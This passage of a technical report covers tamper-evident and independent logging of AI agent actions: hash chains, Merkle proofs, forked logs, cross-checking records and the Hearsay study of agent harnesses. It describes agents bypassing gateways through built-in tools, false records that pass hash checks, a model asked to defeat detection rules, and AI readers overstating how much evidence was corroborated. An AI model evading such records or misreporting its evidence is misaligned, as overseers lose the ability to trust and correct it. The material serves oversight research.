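       A1-2      A3-4       A5-6      A7-8
       /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
      h1  h2    h3  h4     h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, A3-4 is the hash of h3 joined to h4, and A1-4 is the hash of A1-2 joined to A3-4. Changing record 3 changes h3, A3-4, A1-4 and the root. The root can therefore serve as a checkpoint for all eight records.

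Suppose the aviation authority holds the root and the operator discloses only record 3. The operator also supplies the hashes h4, A1-2 and A5-8. The verifier then takes four steps.

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get A3-4.
3. Hash A1-2 with A3-4 to get A1-4.
4. Hash A1-4 with A5-8 to get the root, and compare it with the authority's copy.

If they match, record 3 was in the log when the operator sent the checkpoint and has not changed since. This check, called an inclusion proof, does not require the operator to disclose the other seven records, which could matter if they concern other customers' deliveries.

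In a Merkle tree, doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for one record in a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes.

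Small details of how a Merkle tree is built can affect its security. Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without this difference, someone could try to pass off an inner part of the tree as a record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also defines the shape of the tree for any number of records. The prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues instead repeats the last hash when the number of records is not a power of two. A log of three records then has the same root as a log in which the third record appears twice, so a verifier must also check the sequence numbers.

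### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one checkpoint covers one record. The aviation authority may also want to check that today's log still contains everything last week's did, in the same order. With a hash chain, an auditor must go through every record between the two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a tree that provides a much shorter proof. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, and its term for the proof is "consistency proof".

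The simplest case is a log that has grown from four records to eight. The authority's old checkpoint is A1-4, and the operator supplies one more hash, A5-8. If hashing the two together gives the new root, the first four records are the same in both versions.

The check takes a little more work when the old log had three records, because its root was the hash of A1-2 and h3. The operator supplies h3, h4, A1-2 and A5-8. The verifier first hashes A1-2 with h3, which should give the old checkpoint, then combines h3 with h4, the result with A1-2, and that result with A5-8, which should give the new root. The same h3 and A1-2 go into both calculations, so if both results match, the three original records are still in place. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the height of the tree, so a log of about a million records needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

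### Two versions of the same log

Suppose the drone operator keeps two versions of its log. It shows the aviation authority a version with the battery reading at 15:41, and its insurer a version with the reading at 16:04. Each version has its own valid hash chain, Merkle tree and checkpoint, so both readers can verify every proof. This is a forked log, and nobody can detect it by examining only one version.

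The authority and the insurer can detect a forked log by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover the same number of records, they should be identical. If one covers more records, the operator should be able to supply a consistency proof between them, which it cannot do for a forked log. Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on to auditors immediately, and require the auditors to compare the checkpoints they receive. At least one auditor has to be honest. They also say that tampering cannot be detected if nobody ever examines the log.

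Certificate Transparency's specification does not include a way for clients to compare checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log could show different clients different views, and conclude that clients must treat each log as a trusted third party. So even a well-designed public log needs some trust or an organised exchange of checkpoints.

Companies that work together can hold some of the outside checkpoints for each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines periodically record the current value of one another's hash chains in their own logs, so that anyone altering one log would also have to alter the others. An action record with a delegation field already does something similar. For example, D-17's record includes the hash of the pharmacy's request. If the pharmacy chains its log, that hash depends on everything the pharmacy had logged up to then, so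 the drone operator holds a checkpoint of the pharmacy's log.

### What each layer caught in tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by adding the layers one at a time to a simulated log of 10,000 events. They tested each type of tampering at ten positions in the log and ran the verifier.

| Tampering | Plain log or eight-field schema | With hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
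|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The schema did not help detect tampering, because well-designed fields do not make a log tamper-evident.

The chain detected tampering at 90% of the positions tested, missing only the last record in the log. The team tested ten of the 10,000 positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. Had they tested all 10,000, the chain would presumably have missed only one. The result confirms the weakness of the last record but is weak evidence of how often tampering would escape detection in practice.

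The Merkle tree's 100% detection rate also depends on what the attacker can do. The tree caught changes to the last record because the recorder had already stored a root for each batch of 100 events, and an edited record no longer matched that root. The test evidently altered records without recomputing the later hashes, or the chain would have missed far more changes. An intruder who controlled the machine could rebuild the chain, the tree and the stored root. The team accepts that if an intruder deletes records from the end of the log, detecting the deletion requires a copy kept elsewhere.

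The team detected forks only with anchoring, by comparing the second branch with roots it had placed on a blockchain. It did not test signed digests or an outside timestamping service. The comparison exposed the fork because the two branches had different roots, so a root held by an aviation authority would have shown the same mismatch.

The full system added little time or storage. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, so it added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the larger figures as the amount added, but they are totals. At one event per second, the full record takes up about 44 megabytes a day. When the team replayed 38 events from real SWE-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

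The recorder occasionally pauses, which the median does not show. After every hundredth event, it builds a tree and signs a message to the blockchain, which took around 30 milliseconds. A baggage tractor moving at 5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in that time, so a recorder on a vehicle should do this work without delaying the brakes. The team expects a production system to submit its anchors in the background.

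Tamper-evidence takes much more computing for operating-system logs, which record far more events. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues found that one earlier tamper-evident logger used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the program it was monitoring. Under heavy load, Nitro lost almost no data, while the systems they compared it with lost between 31% and 98%. A hash chain over the surviving records would still pass verification, so it would not reveal the loss.

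### Where to keep the checkpoint

There are several places to put a checkpoint or the log itself, and each asks the verifier to trust somebody different.

| Method | How it works | Whom or what the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The device accepts new data but refuses changes | Whoever builds, runs and guards the device |
| Signed digest | A service regularly signs hashes of the log | The holder of the signing key |
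| Timestamping authority | An outside body signs a hash together with the time | The authority's honesty, key and clock |
| Transparency log | An outside operator adds the hash to a public Merkle tree | The log's operator, unless auditors compare checkpoints |
| Public blockchain | Many independent computers keep a copy of the hash | The network, to keep running and not reverse its history |

Write-once storage is the only method in the table that can physically prevent changes to the log. Schneier and Kelsey mention writable CDs and paper printouts, and recall that the astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Write-once storage gives outsiders less assurance, because they must trust that the operator did not swap the disc. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits.

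Signed digests are already in everyday use in CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail issues a digest each hour containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a chain. AWS's checking tool works backwards through the chain and reports any period it cannot verify because a digest is missing or invalid. As AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains, CloudTrail signs with a private key unique to each region. A drone company that uses CloudTrail does not hold that key, so the digests would be some evidence in a dispute with the pharmacy, but much weaker evidence in a dispute with Amazon, which controls the key.

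A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. Sharif's draft has an optional field for such a statement, in the standard RFC 3161 format. The timestamp makes a record hard to backdate, but it may not expose a fork. An operator could have both versions of its log timestamped at the time and choose between them later. To prevent that, the authority or somebody else would have to keep a list of every checkpoint the operator submitted, and readers would have to check it.

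A transparency log keeps a public list of checkpoints. The verifier can ask for proof that the operator's checkpoint is on the list and that no earlier entry has been changed or removed. The remaining risk is that the log's own operator shows different lists to different people.

### For and against a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain using the dispute between two organisations whose agents work together. Even if the two had never agreed on a timestamping authority or a transparency log, anyone with the relevant records and proofs could check the checkpoints each had placed on a public blockchain. The checkpoints would also survive if one company went bankrupt. In the team's comparison, no other method offers this without prior agreement.

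A blockchain requires more trust than this suggests. The verifier has to learn which entries belong to which company, and the design relies on the company to publish its identity separately. Otherwise the company could anchor two histories under two names. The blockchain also holds only the checkpoint, so if the operator loses or withholds the records, the hash proves that a log existed but not what it contained. Many of the cheaper networks also rely on one company to put transactions in order, although users can generally bypass that company if it refuses their transactions.

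A blockchain does not establish the order of events. Brömme notes that when several agents submit hashes at once, their order on the chain may depend on fees and delays. Brömme's design uses a blockchain, but Brömme accepts that timestamping, transparency logs or a ledger with restricted membership could do the same job under different assumptions about trust.

*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposes that nearby cars supply their own data after a crash, while other cars in the area confirm it and create a block. The motor vehicle department then stores the block permanently, so the scheme still depends on a central authority. The witnessing cars seem more valuable than the blockchain, because their data could contradict a false speed reading. On an empty road there would be no witnesses and no block, and the team had not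 yet tried the scheme on a testbed.

A blockchain is probably unnecessary for most safety-critical operations. Airlines, drone operators and vehicle makers already answer to an authority that could receive a 32-byte hash every few minutes. The case for a blockchain is stronger when agents from different companies or countries deal with one another and no single authority covers them all.

Price is no longer much of an objection to anchoring events on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network. They also projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, at one event per second, on Ethereum and on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Fees vary widely, so the projected costs are only illustrative.

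| Events per checkpoint | Period left exposed | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The exposed period is the stretch of recent history that an intruder or operator could rewrite before the next checkpoint. D-17 landed 11 minutes after the dispatcher changed its route. A checkpoint every 100 seconds would have fixed the record of the new route long before anyone knew there was a problem. With a checkpoint every 17 minutes, both events could have fallen in the same exposed period, and the operator could have rewritten the records of both.

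Scheduling checkpoints by event count is risky. If they come every 100 events, a dispatcher that logs one event a minute would go 100 minutes between checkpoints. A time limit avoids this, and an extra checkpoint straight after any abnormal landing would add little overhead. Someone outside the company also has to notice when a checkpoint is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can deliberately delay anchoring, and that only an outside watcher would catch it.

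## Why a second, independent record is needed for completeness

Operators often keep several copies of a log, but the copies contain only what the original logger recorded. If the drone dispatcher's logger fails to record a route change, the change is missing from every copy. A backup on another server still protects against a disk failure, and a copy held by an outsider exposes later edits, as a checkpoint does.

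An independent record comes from a component that neither the AI system nor its harness controls. If the dispatch gateway makes its own entry for each route command it forwards, its log can contain a command that the dispatcher's log lacks. Storing a log somewhere else does not make it independent, because a gateway that only stores the entries the dispatcher sends it holds another copy of the dispatcher's log.

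### Failures that affect both recorders

Suppose two recorders each miss 1% of actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1% of 1% of the time, or 100 times in a million actions.

Now suppose a tenth of each recorder's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a power cut or a bug in a shared software library. Both recorders then miss the same 0.1% of actions. Each also misses 0.9% for reasons of its own, and these misses overlap on 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008% of actions. In total, about 0.11% of actions are missing from both records, or roughly 1,080 in a million, which is about eleven times as many as if all the misses were independent.

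Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. In the example, halving the misses unique to each recorder would still leave the joint gap just above 0.1%, while halving the shared misses would reduce it to about 0.06%. A third recorder with the same weakness would hardly help. Spending money on separating the recorders is therefore more effective than spending it on improving each one.

Two recording programs can fail on the same input. Dai and colleagues used two programs to write an outside ledger of agents' runs, and both crashed on a single run containing 4.5 million escaped null characters. The team could rebuild that run's ledger only because the harness's file was still on disk.

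The arithmetic also assumes that misses are random, which is probably optimistic. A tool an engineer connects in a hurry may bypass both loggers, and an agent that finds a way around a gateway may use a route that the agent's own log also misses. The actions missing from both records are then likely to be the unusual ones, which investigators need most.

Complete independence is rare, since two recorders in one company usually share a power supply, a clock source or an administrator. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who describes a record as "verified" should state who or what validated it, what evidence the validator used and how the validator is separated from the system it checks. If full independence is impossible, the statement should list the shared assumptions and the remaining risk.

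### Comparing two records in both directions

Reconciliation means matching the entries in two records one by one. For example, the dispatcher's log and the gateway's log might each list 40 route changes for the same afternoon, with only 39 entries in common. Matching the entries would reveal the unpaired one in each log, which comparing totals would miss.

Checking each entry in the gateway's log against the agent's log tests whether the agent's log is complete. The reverse check tests whether the actions in the agent's log took place. The mismatches these checks can find have quite different explanations.

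| Mismatch | Possible explanations | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry only in the gateway's log | The agent's logger dropped it; the agent acted outside its logged path; somebody else used the agent's account; the network delivered one command twice | The identity of the sending program; a unique number for each command |
| Entry only in the agent's log | The command failed on the way; it took a route around the gateway; the gateway dropped the entry; the agent's entry is false | The drone's own data on whether its route changed |
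| Entries match but their contents differ | Software changed the command in between; two programs encoded the same content differently | The original contents |
| Entries match but their order breaks a rule | A clock was wrong; the approval really did come after the action | Sequence numbers and estimates of clock error |

An action missing from both logs produces no mismatch at all.

Clock error can both create mismatches and hide them. If the gateway's clock is five seconds fast and the matching program allows a difference of two seconds, no entries pair up by time, and every action looks like two discrepancies. Allowing a full minute fixes this, but the program might then pair a command missing from one log with a similar command missing from the other, hiding both gaps. Clock error also matters at the edges of a period, because an email can be sent on 31 March by one clock and on 1 April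 by the other.

A correlation identifier removes most of this guesswork. However, if the agent assigns the identifier, a command that it does not log may not have one. The gateway should therefore also number every command itself.

Shared accounts are harder to deal with. They are one reason nobody can say who sent the unlogged fourth email in the example from Zhao and colleagues. The suggested remedy is for the gateway to record which client program sent each email.

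The problem is probably widespread. Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents usually inherit their developers' keys and tokens, so services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its developer's. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens that anyone who obtains them can use.

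Reconciliation also depends on every action passing through the gateway. Kodathala tested two harnesses that kept their built-in tools alongside an external gateway, and found that the model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool without consulting the gateway. An operator who adds a gateway must also block other routes to the same actions.

### Three verdicts on a claim

A mismatch shows only that the records disagree. To judge the operator's conduct, an auditor also needs to know exactly what the operator claimed. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it is not auditable, whatever the logs contain.

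In the example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts prior approval of a batch. It relies on the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants (permissions for a named recipient and attachment), and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

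An audit of such a claim can end in three ways.

- **Contradicted** means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported** means that there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and that each action complied.
- **Undecidable** covers everything else, and the auditor must name the missing record.

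The email case gives the auditor five sets of evidence, each with its own result.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not record any emails |
| One email for which the grant, the agent's entry and the delivery agree | This email met the policy |
| One email with a confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email violated the policy, and the March claim is contradicted |
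| One email with no grant reference, for an hour in which the server's log is missing | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's | Undecidable for this email |

The email with only a chat confirmation went to a press address on 6 March, and that one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Had it not been sent, the claim would still be unsupported until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant. The verdict also does not establish the user's state of mind.

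### Why a log from the audited party alone is not enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule for reading the audited party's own log can return "supported". The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, and a rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log, while independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

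The argument compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In the first history, the agent sends emails A and B, each with a valid grant. The claim is true.
2. In the second, the agent also sends email C without a grant and does not log it. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log lists A and B in both histories, so a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only sound verdict is "undecidable".

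The same reasoning applies to a log of any length. If the claim is true, one can imagine a history with one more violation that the agent did not log. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, because the entries for A and B are identical in both histories and pass every check.

A complete gateway log would differ between the two histories because it would include email C in only one of them. The entry for that email shows only that the agent sent it. If a complete grant log contains no grant for the email, the two logs together contradict the claim.

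Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. The proof shows only that independent coverage is necessary, not that any particular gateway provides enough of it.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that the audited party never logs an action it did not take. Without this assumption, the log still could not prove completeness, because even more histories would fit the same entries. Some contradictions would be weaker, though. In the case of the press email, the gateway record shows a delivery from a shared account, and only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. An operator has little reason to invent a violation, but a faulty or hijacked agent might log one that never happened.

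A more serious difficulty is deciding who counts as independent. In the email case, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the gateway's log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, which is probably good enough for an internal audit. When a regulator investigates the firm, however, the audited party is the whole firm, which owns all three logs. The proof then applies to the three logs together, so the regulator would need a record from outside the firm, such as the logs of the recipients' mail servers.

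We also need evidence that the second writer is accurate and complete. Contradicting the March claim depends on a complete grant log, so that log's completeness needs evidence too. Unbroken sequence numbers and a record of when the server was running would help. An auditor could also send test emails without warning and check that each one appears in the second log. These checks can justify confidence in the second log, but they cannot prove that it is complete.

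A rule that must never be wrong is also stricter than ordinary audit practice. Financial auditors use samples and ignore errors too small to matter, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately exclude both practices. A safety authority might accept a small risk of error and reach a conclusion from a sample, but the sample would have to come from outside the operator's log. For example, the authority could observe a hundred drones at random and look for each in the log, which would give a usable estimate of how many flights are missing.

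Finally, the proof applies only where a violation could leave every independent record unchanged. Software actions that don't pass through a gateway could realistically do this. Physical actions tend to leave traces. For example, D-17's forced landing in a supermarket car park probably had several witnesses. Such traces may reveal an unlogged flight, but they are too patchy to show that there were no others.

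Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on real audits. They propose doing so by planting known violations, removing some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### What agent harnesses record in practice

*Hearsay*, the study by Dai and colleagues, examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

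A language model read the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each judgement. A model from another vendor also found no such record, and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. People rechecked some of the model's other judgements but not this one. The study excluded harnesses without public source code, so some widely used products could be better or worse.

The team then added a hash chain to one harness's record and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain was valid in all 28, as the proof would predict. Comparing the records with a ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false records in every run.

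Records also had gaps when nobody interfered. The team ran SWE-agent, the programming harness that discards some of the model's replies, 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 19 of those runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing, or 9%, far above the 1% in the example of the two recorders. SWE-agent had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the gaps mostly concern actions that were attempted but not completed. A safety investigator may still want to know what a system tried to do before something stopped it.

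Among 365 unaltered records, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from one harness, SWE-agent. A reader could not have identified those 33 from the records alone.

### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot a false record by reading it carefully. They ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave the records to three AI models and to human volunteers. The readers were good at finding what had gone wrong in the program. With the harness's record, the three models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code.

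The readers were much worse at noticing alterations. The team made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, and each reader judged copies without seeing the matching originals.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the false records, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered ones. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem if tampering were rare. If one record in a hundred were false, Claude would raise about ten false alarms for each false record it caught.

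These rates apply to fairly careful changes. The team revised its alterations until a Claude model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. A DeepSeek model still did slightly better than chance. Stronger readers might catch more, but they too would have only one account to read.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether anything beyond the agent's own words corroborated them. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as corroborated, while a mechanical rule found corroboration for 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. When an AI-written incident summary describes its findings as corroborated, investigators should therefore check who wrote the underlying passages.

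### Results with an outside ledger

The outside ledger recorded the harness's messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed, which are events a harness cannot avoid. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. The comparison had to be mechanical because just giving the ledger to the AI readers barely changed how often they named the fault.

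For the main test, the team fixed all the matching rules before collecting any records. It then did 84 runs with GPT-5.5 across three harnesses and altered 66 copies of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the altered copies. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records for containing material that the ledger lacked. It correctly reported that 15 of them were missing material that the ledger contained, which was the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

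Zero false alarms in 84 records is a good result, though with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The rules can also detect mismatched records. When the team compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different run, the program flagged every one.

In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations in previously unseen records, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the team had named in advance. Most of these 37 contained a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. After the team added exceptions for such cases, the number of unaltered records flagged fell to one. Operators should expect to tune the rules for each log format, and again whenever a supplier changes the format.

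The team also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to defeat them once in each of 100 records. The original rules caught 65 attempts. After the first 50 attempts, the team changed one line, and the revised rules caught all 50 in the second round. But the stricter rules also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

### Limits of the Hearsay results

The main comparison assumes that the operator running the ledger is honest. After an accident, that may be disputed, since an operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies can help check the ledger. In the main test, the copies of all 708 model calls matched it byte for byte. For two harnesses added later, however, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so this third record was also incomplete.

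A ledger of model traffic also omits the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model. For that output, the ledger contains only the exit code of the process that produced it, a number that indicates success or failure. The last output may be the most important one in an accident. One of the two missed alterations was in such an output.

The harness may also give the model the same false information that it records, in which case the ledger's copy of the model traffic contains the falsehood too. In a separate test, the process records, which show what the software did, exposed this in all 11 runs where it happened and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

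All of these were programming tasks of at most seven minutes. In the main test, each task ran in a closed environment whose only network exit was the logging proxy, a relay that records what passes through it. Few physical operations are so well contained. A drone can receive commands over several radio links, and a technician can plug in a laptop. The study provides strong evidence that comparing two writers' accounts works better than reading one, but its detection rates probably do not apply to a fleet of drones.

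### Attested hardware as a partial answer

If the operator runs the gateway, outsiders need a reason to trust it. One option is to run it in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that protects its code and data even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone elsewhere can check this environment by remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing it, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An aviation authority could compare the fingerprint with that of a published gateway program. A match is evidence that the approved program started on genuine hardware. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints and trust in the manufacturer.

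Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder cannot record an action that bypasses it, so they suggest adding an attested gateway as future work. An outsider could then check that the gateway is running the published program, rather than trust that the operator left the recording switched on. The team accepts that a stolen attestation key, or a channel outside the protected region, could still defeat the arrangement.

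Two related designs attest more than the gateway. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a published wrapper program handles everything that enters and leaves a private agent. Each response comes with a signed report containing its hash, so the recipient can check that the response came through the wrapper. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which also measures the agent's code, models, policy and inputs. Both designs can show which software produced a given result, but neither design's reports reveal an action that took another route.

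Keeping credentials away from the agent can close some of those routes. Ganesan proposes a separate authenticator that holds the keys for every outside service. The agent cannot use a service without the authenticator's signature, and the authenticator records each request as it signs or refuses it. Each signed request also carries the latest hash of the authenticator's log, so every service receives a checkpoint of that log. Regular signed "heartbeat" messages reveal any period when the authenticator was not running.

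This protection does not cover actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file. The harness can report these actions, and the log labels the reports as coming from the harness itself. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and does not require it to resist attackers who have administrator access to a developer's machine.

Under this scheme, drone D-17 would accept a route command only if the gateway's hardware key had signed it. An unlogged command from the dispatcher would then have no effect, so the gateway's log would cover every route change the dispatcher could make. The log would not cover decisions by the drone's own autopilot, and even an attested gateway would still record a battery reading that was 24 minutes old.

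### Receipts from the other side

The service that receives an agent's request can also write the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello in which the service signs a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

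This arrangement is attractive for disputes between companies because the second writer already exists and belongs to another party. Figuera acknowledges three weaknesses: an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, a service may collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have no incentive to issue receipts.

Only the owner's private key can open the receipts. This is another difficulty for accident investigators, because the owner may be the company under investigation. If the owner loses the key, no one can read the contents, and the first version of Sello has no provision for a spare key. An aviation authority that wanted to rely on such receipts would need its own way to read them.

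### Cost and privacy

The delay is usually small. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each agent action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. The logging proxy in the Hearsay study took about 1.2 milliseconds. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. The team's version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote files at each step and the ledger kept every rewrite.

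For safety-critical equipment, the more important drawback of a gateway is that it can fail. If every command must pass through it, the operator has to decide whether commands should still go through when it stops working. Blocking them keeps the record complete but could leave a drone without a new route in a storm, while letting them through keeps the drone under control but leaves a gap in the record. A recorder that only listens to the traffic avoids this choice because its failure does not affect the commands, but it cannot block a command that it has failed to record.

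A second record also creates a second collection of personal data, often held by people who did not previously have access to it. The Hearsay ledger is an extreme case, since it contains every message between the harness and the model. If the agent reads patients' notes or customers' letters, the ledger would include much of their text.

Most claims can be checked with far less data. To check whether a person approved each attachment, the mail gateway needs only the recipient, the time, the sending program and a hash of the file, not the file itself or the text of the email. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields that the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends different views for different readers, so that people affected by an action see only the part that concerns them.

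An operator can therefore save money and protect privacy by deciding, before it designs the second record, which claims it will have to defend. For the drone company, a log of every route command with its time, sender and drone might be enough to show that no unapproved route change went through the gateway. The company would also need to record the dispatcher's exchanges with its model if it wanted to show that the dispatcher never proposed such a change.

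## Recorders in aircraft, road vehicles and robots

Airliners have for decades carried independent recorders, which are armoured units fed by sensors and microphones. Cars now carry simpler versions, and researchers have proposed one for robots. Most of these devices have to survive a crash and work within a fixed amount of memory, so their designers must decide when recording starts and which data to discard first.

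| Device | When it records | What it stores | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder (European rules for aeroplanes) | From before the aircraft can move under its own power until after it no longer can | Speed, height, control positions, engine settings and similar measurements | The last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | While the aircraft has power | Cockpit sound and radio messages | The last 2 hours, or 25 on newer aircraft |
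| Event data recorder in a car (US rules) | When the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deploys | Speed, brake, accelerator, seat belt and airbag data | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 under a 2024 amendment |
| Data storage system for automated driving (UN Regulation 157) | When the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or makes an emergency manoeuvre | The event, its cause, the date and time, and the software version | A list of events, with the oldest overwritten first |
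| Ethical black box (a proposal for robots) | Continuously while the robot operates | Sensor data, internal status and, ideally, reasons for decisions | No legal minimum |

### How the devices work

Flight recorders keep their memory in a heavily protected casing. Certification tests include an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. An underwater beacon helps searchers find the unit. The latest designs also have a battery, so recording can continue if the aircraft's electrical system fails, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's final rule on voice recorders (FAA, 2026). The microphones also pick up background noise and clicks, from which investigators can work out engine speed or the moment a system failed.

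A car's event data recorder is usually part of the airbag controller. It constantly refreshes a few seconds of data and saves them only when an event triggers it. The US rule, Part 563, requires the saved data to be readable after standard crash tests, but has no test for fire or immersion. The rule also requires the device to lock the record of a crash in which an airbag deployed, so that later events cannot overwrite it. It does not require the record to include the date or time.

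The trigger excludes most near misses, because hard braking changes a vehicle's speed by about 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, half of what the rule requires. This kind of recorder would have saved no data when the baggage tractor stopped a metre short of a loader.

An event data recorder can show that a car braked late, but not whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a second device to record this. Its timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. The record must therefore show the order of events that share a timestamp. Otherwise, a driver's attempt to take over after a collision could appear to have come before it.

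China has its own mandatory standard for these devices, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In the US, Part 563 does not cover automated driving software, but California law requires autonomous vehicles to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a read-only format. The data must be kept for three years. California's record of what the sensors detected complements the UN record of who or what was driving.

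The ethical black box is the least developed of the five. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study the ethics of robots, proposed it in 2017 and modelled it on the flight data recorder. Because it would record continuously, it could capture near misses that don't set off a trigger. The hardest part is recording the reasons for a robot's actions, because a robot controlled by a neural network, unlike one that follows explicit rules, has no such rule to log.

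### How overwriting destroys evidence

A cockpit voice recorder records in a loop, replacing its oldest audio with new audio. A crash that cuts the power stops the loop and preserves the recording. When an aircraft lands safely after a serious event, however, the recorder keeps running until somebody stops it, and may overwrite the audio of the event.

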